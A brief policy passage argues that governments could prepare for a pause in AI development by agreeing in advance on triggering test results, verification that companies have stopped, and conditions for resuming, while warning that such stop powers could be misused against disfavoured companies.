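Governments can prepare for a pause without ordering one. They could agree in advance which test results would trigger it, who would check that companies had stopped, and what would allow work to resume. OpenAI's 30-minute rule for severe alerts is a small version of this. The preparation would cost little compared with a year's halt. The main danger is that an official with the power to stop AI projects could use it against a company that had merely displeased the government.
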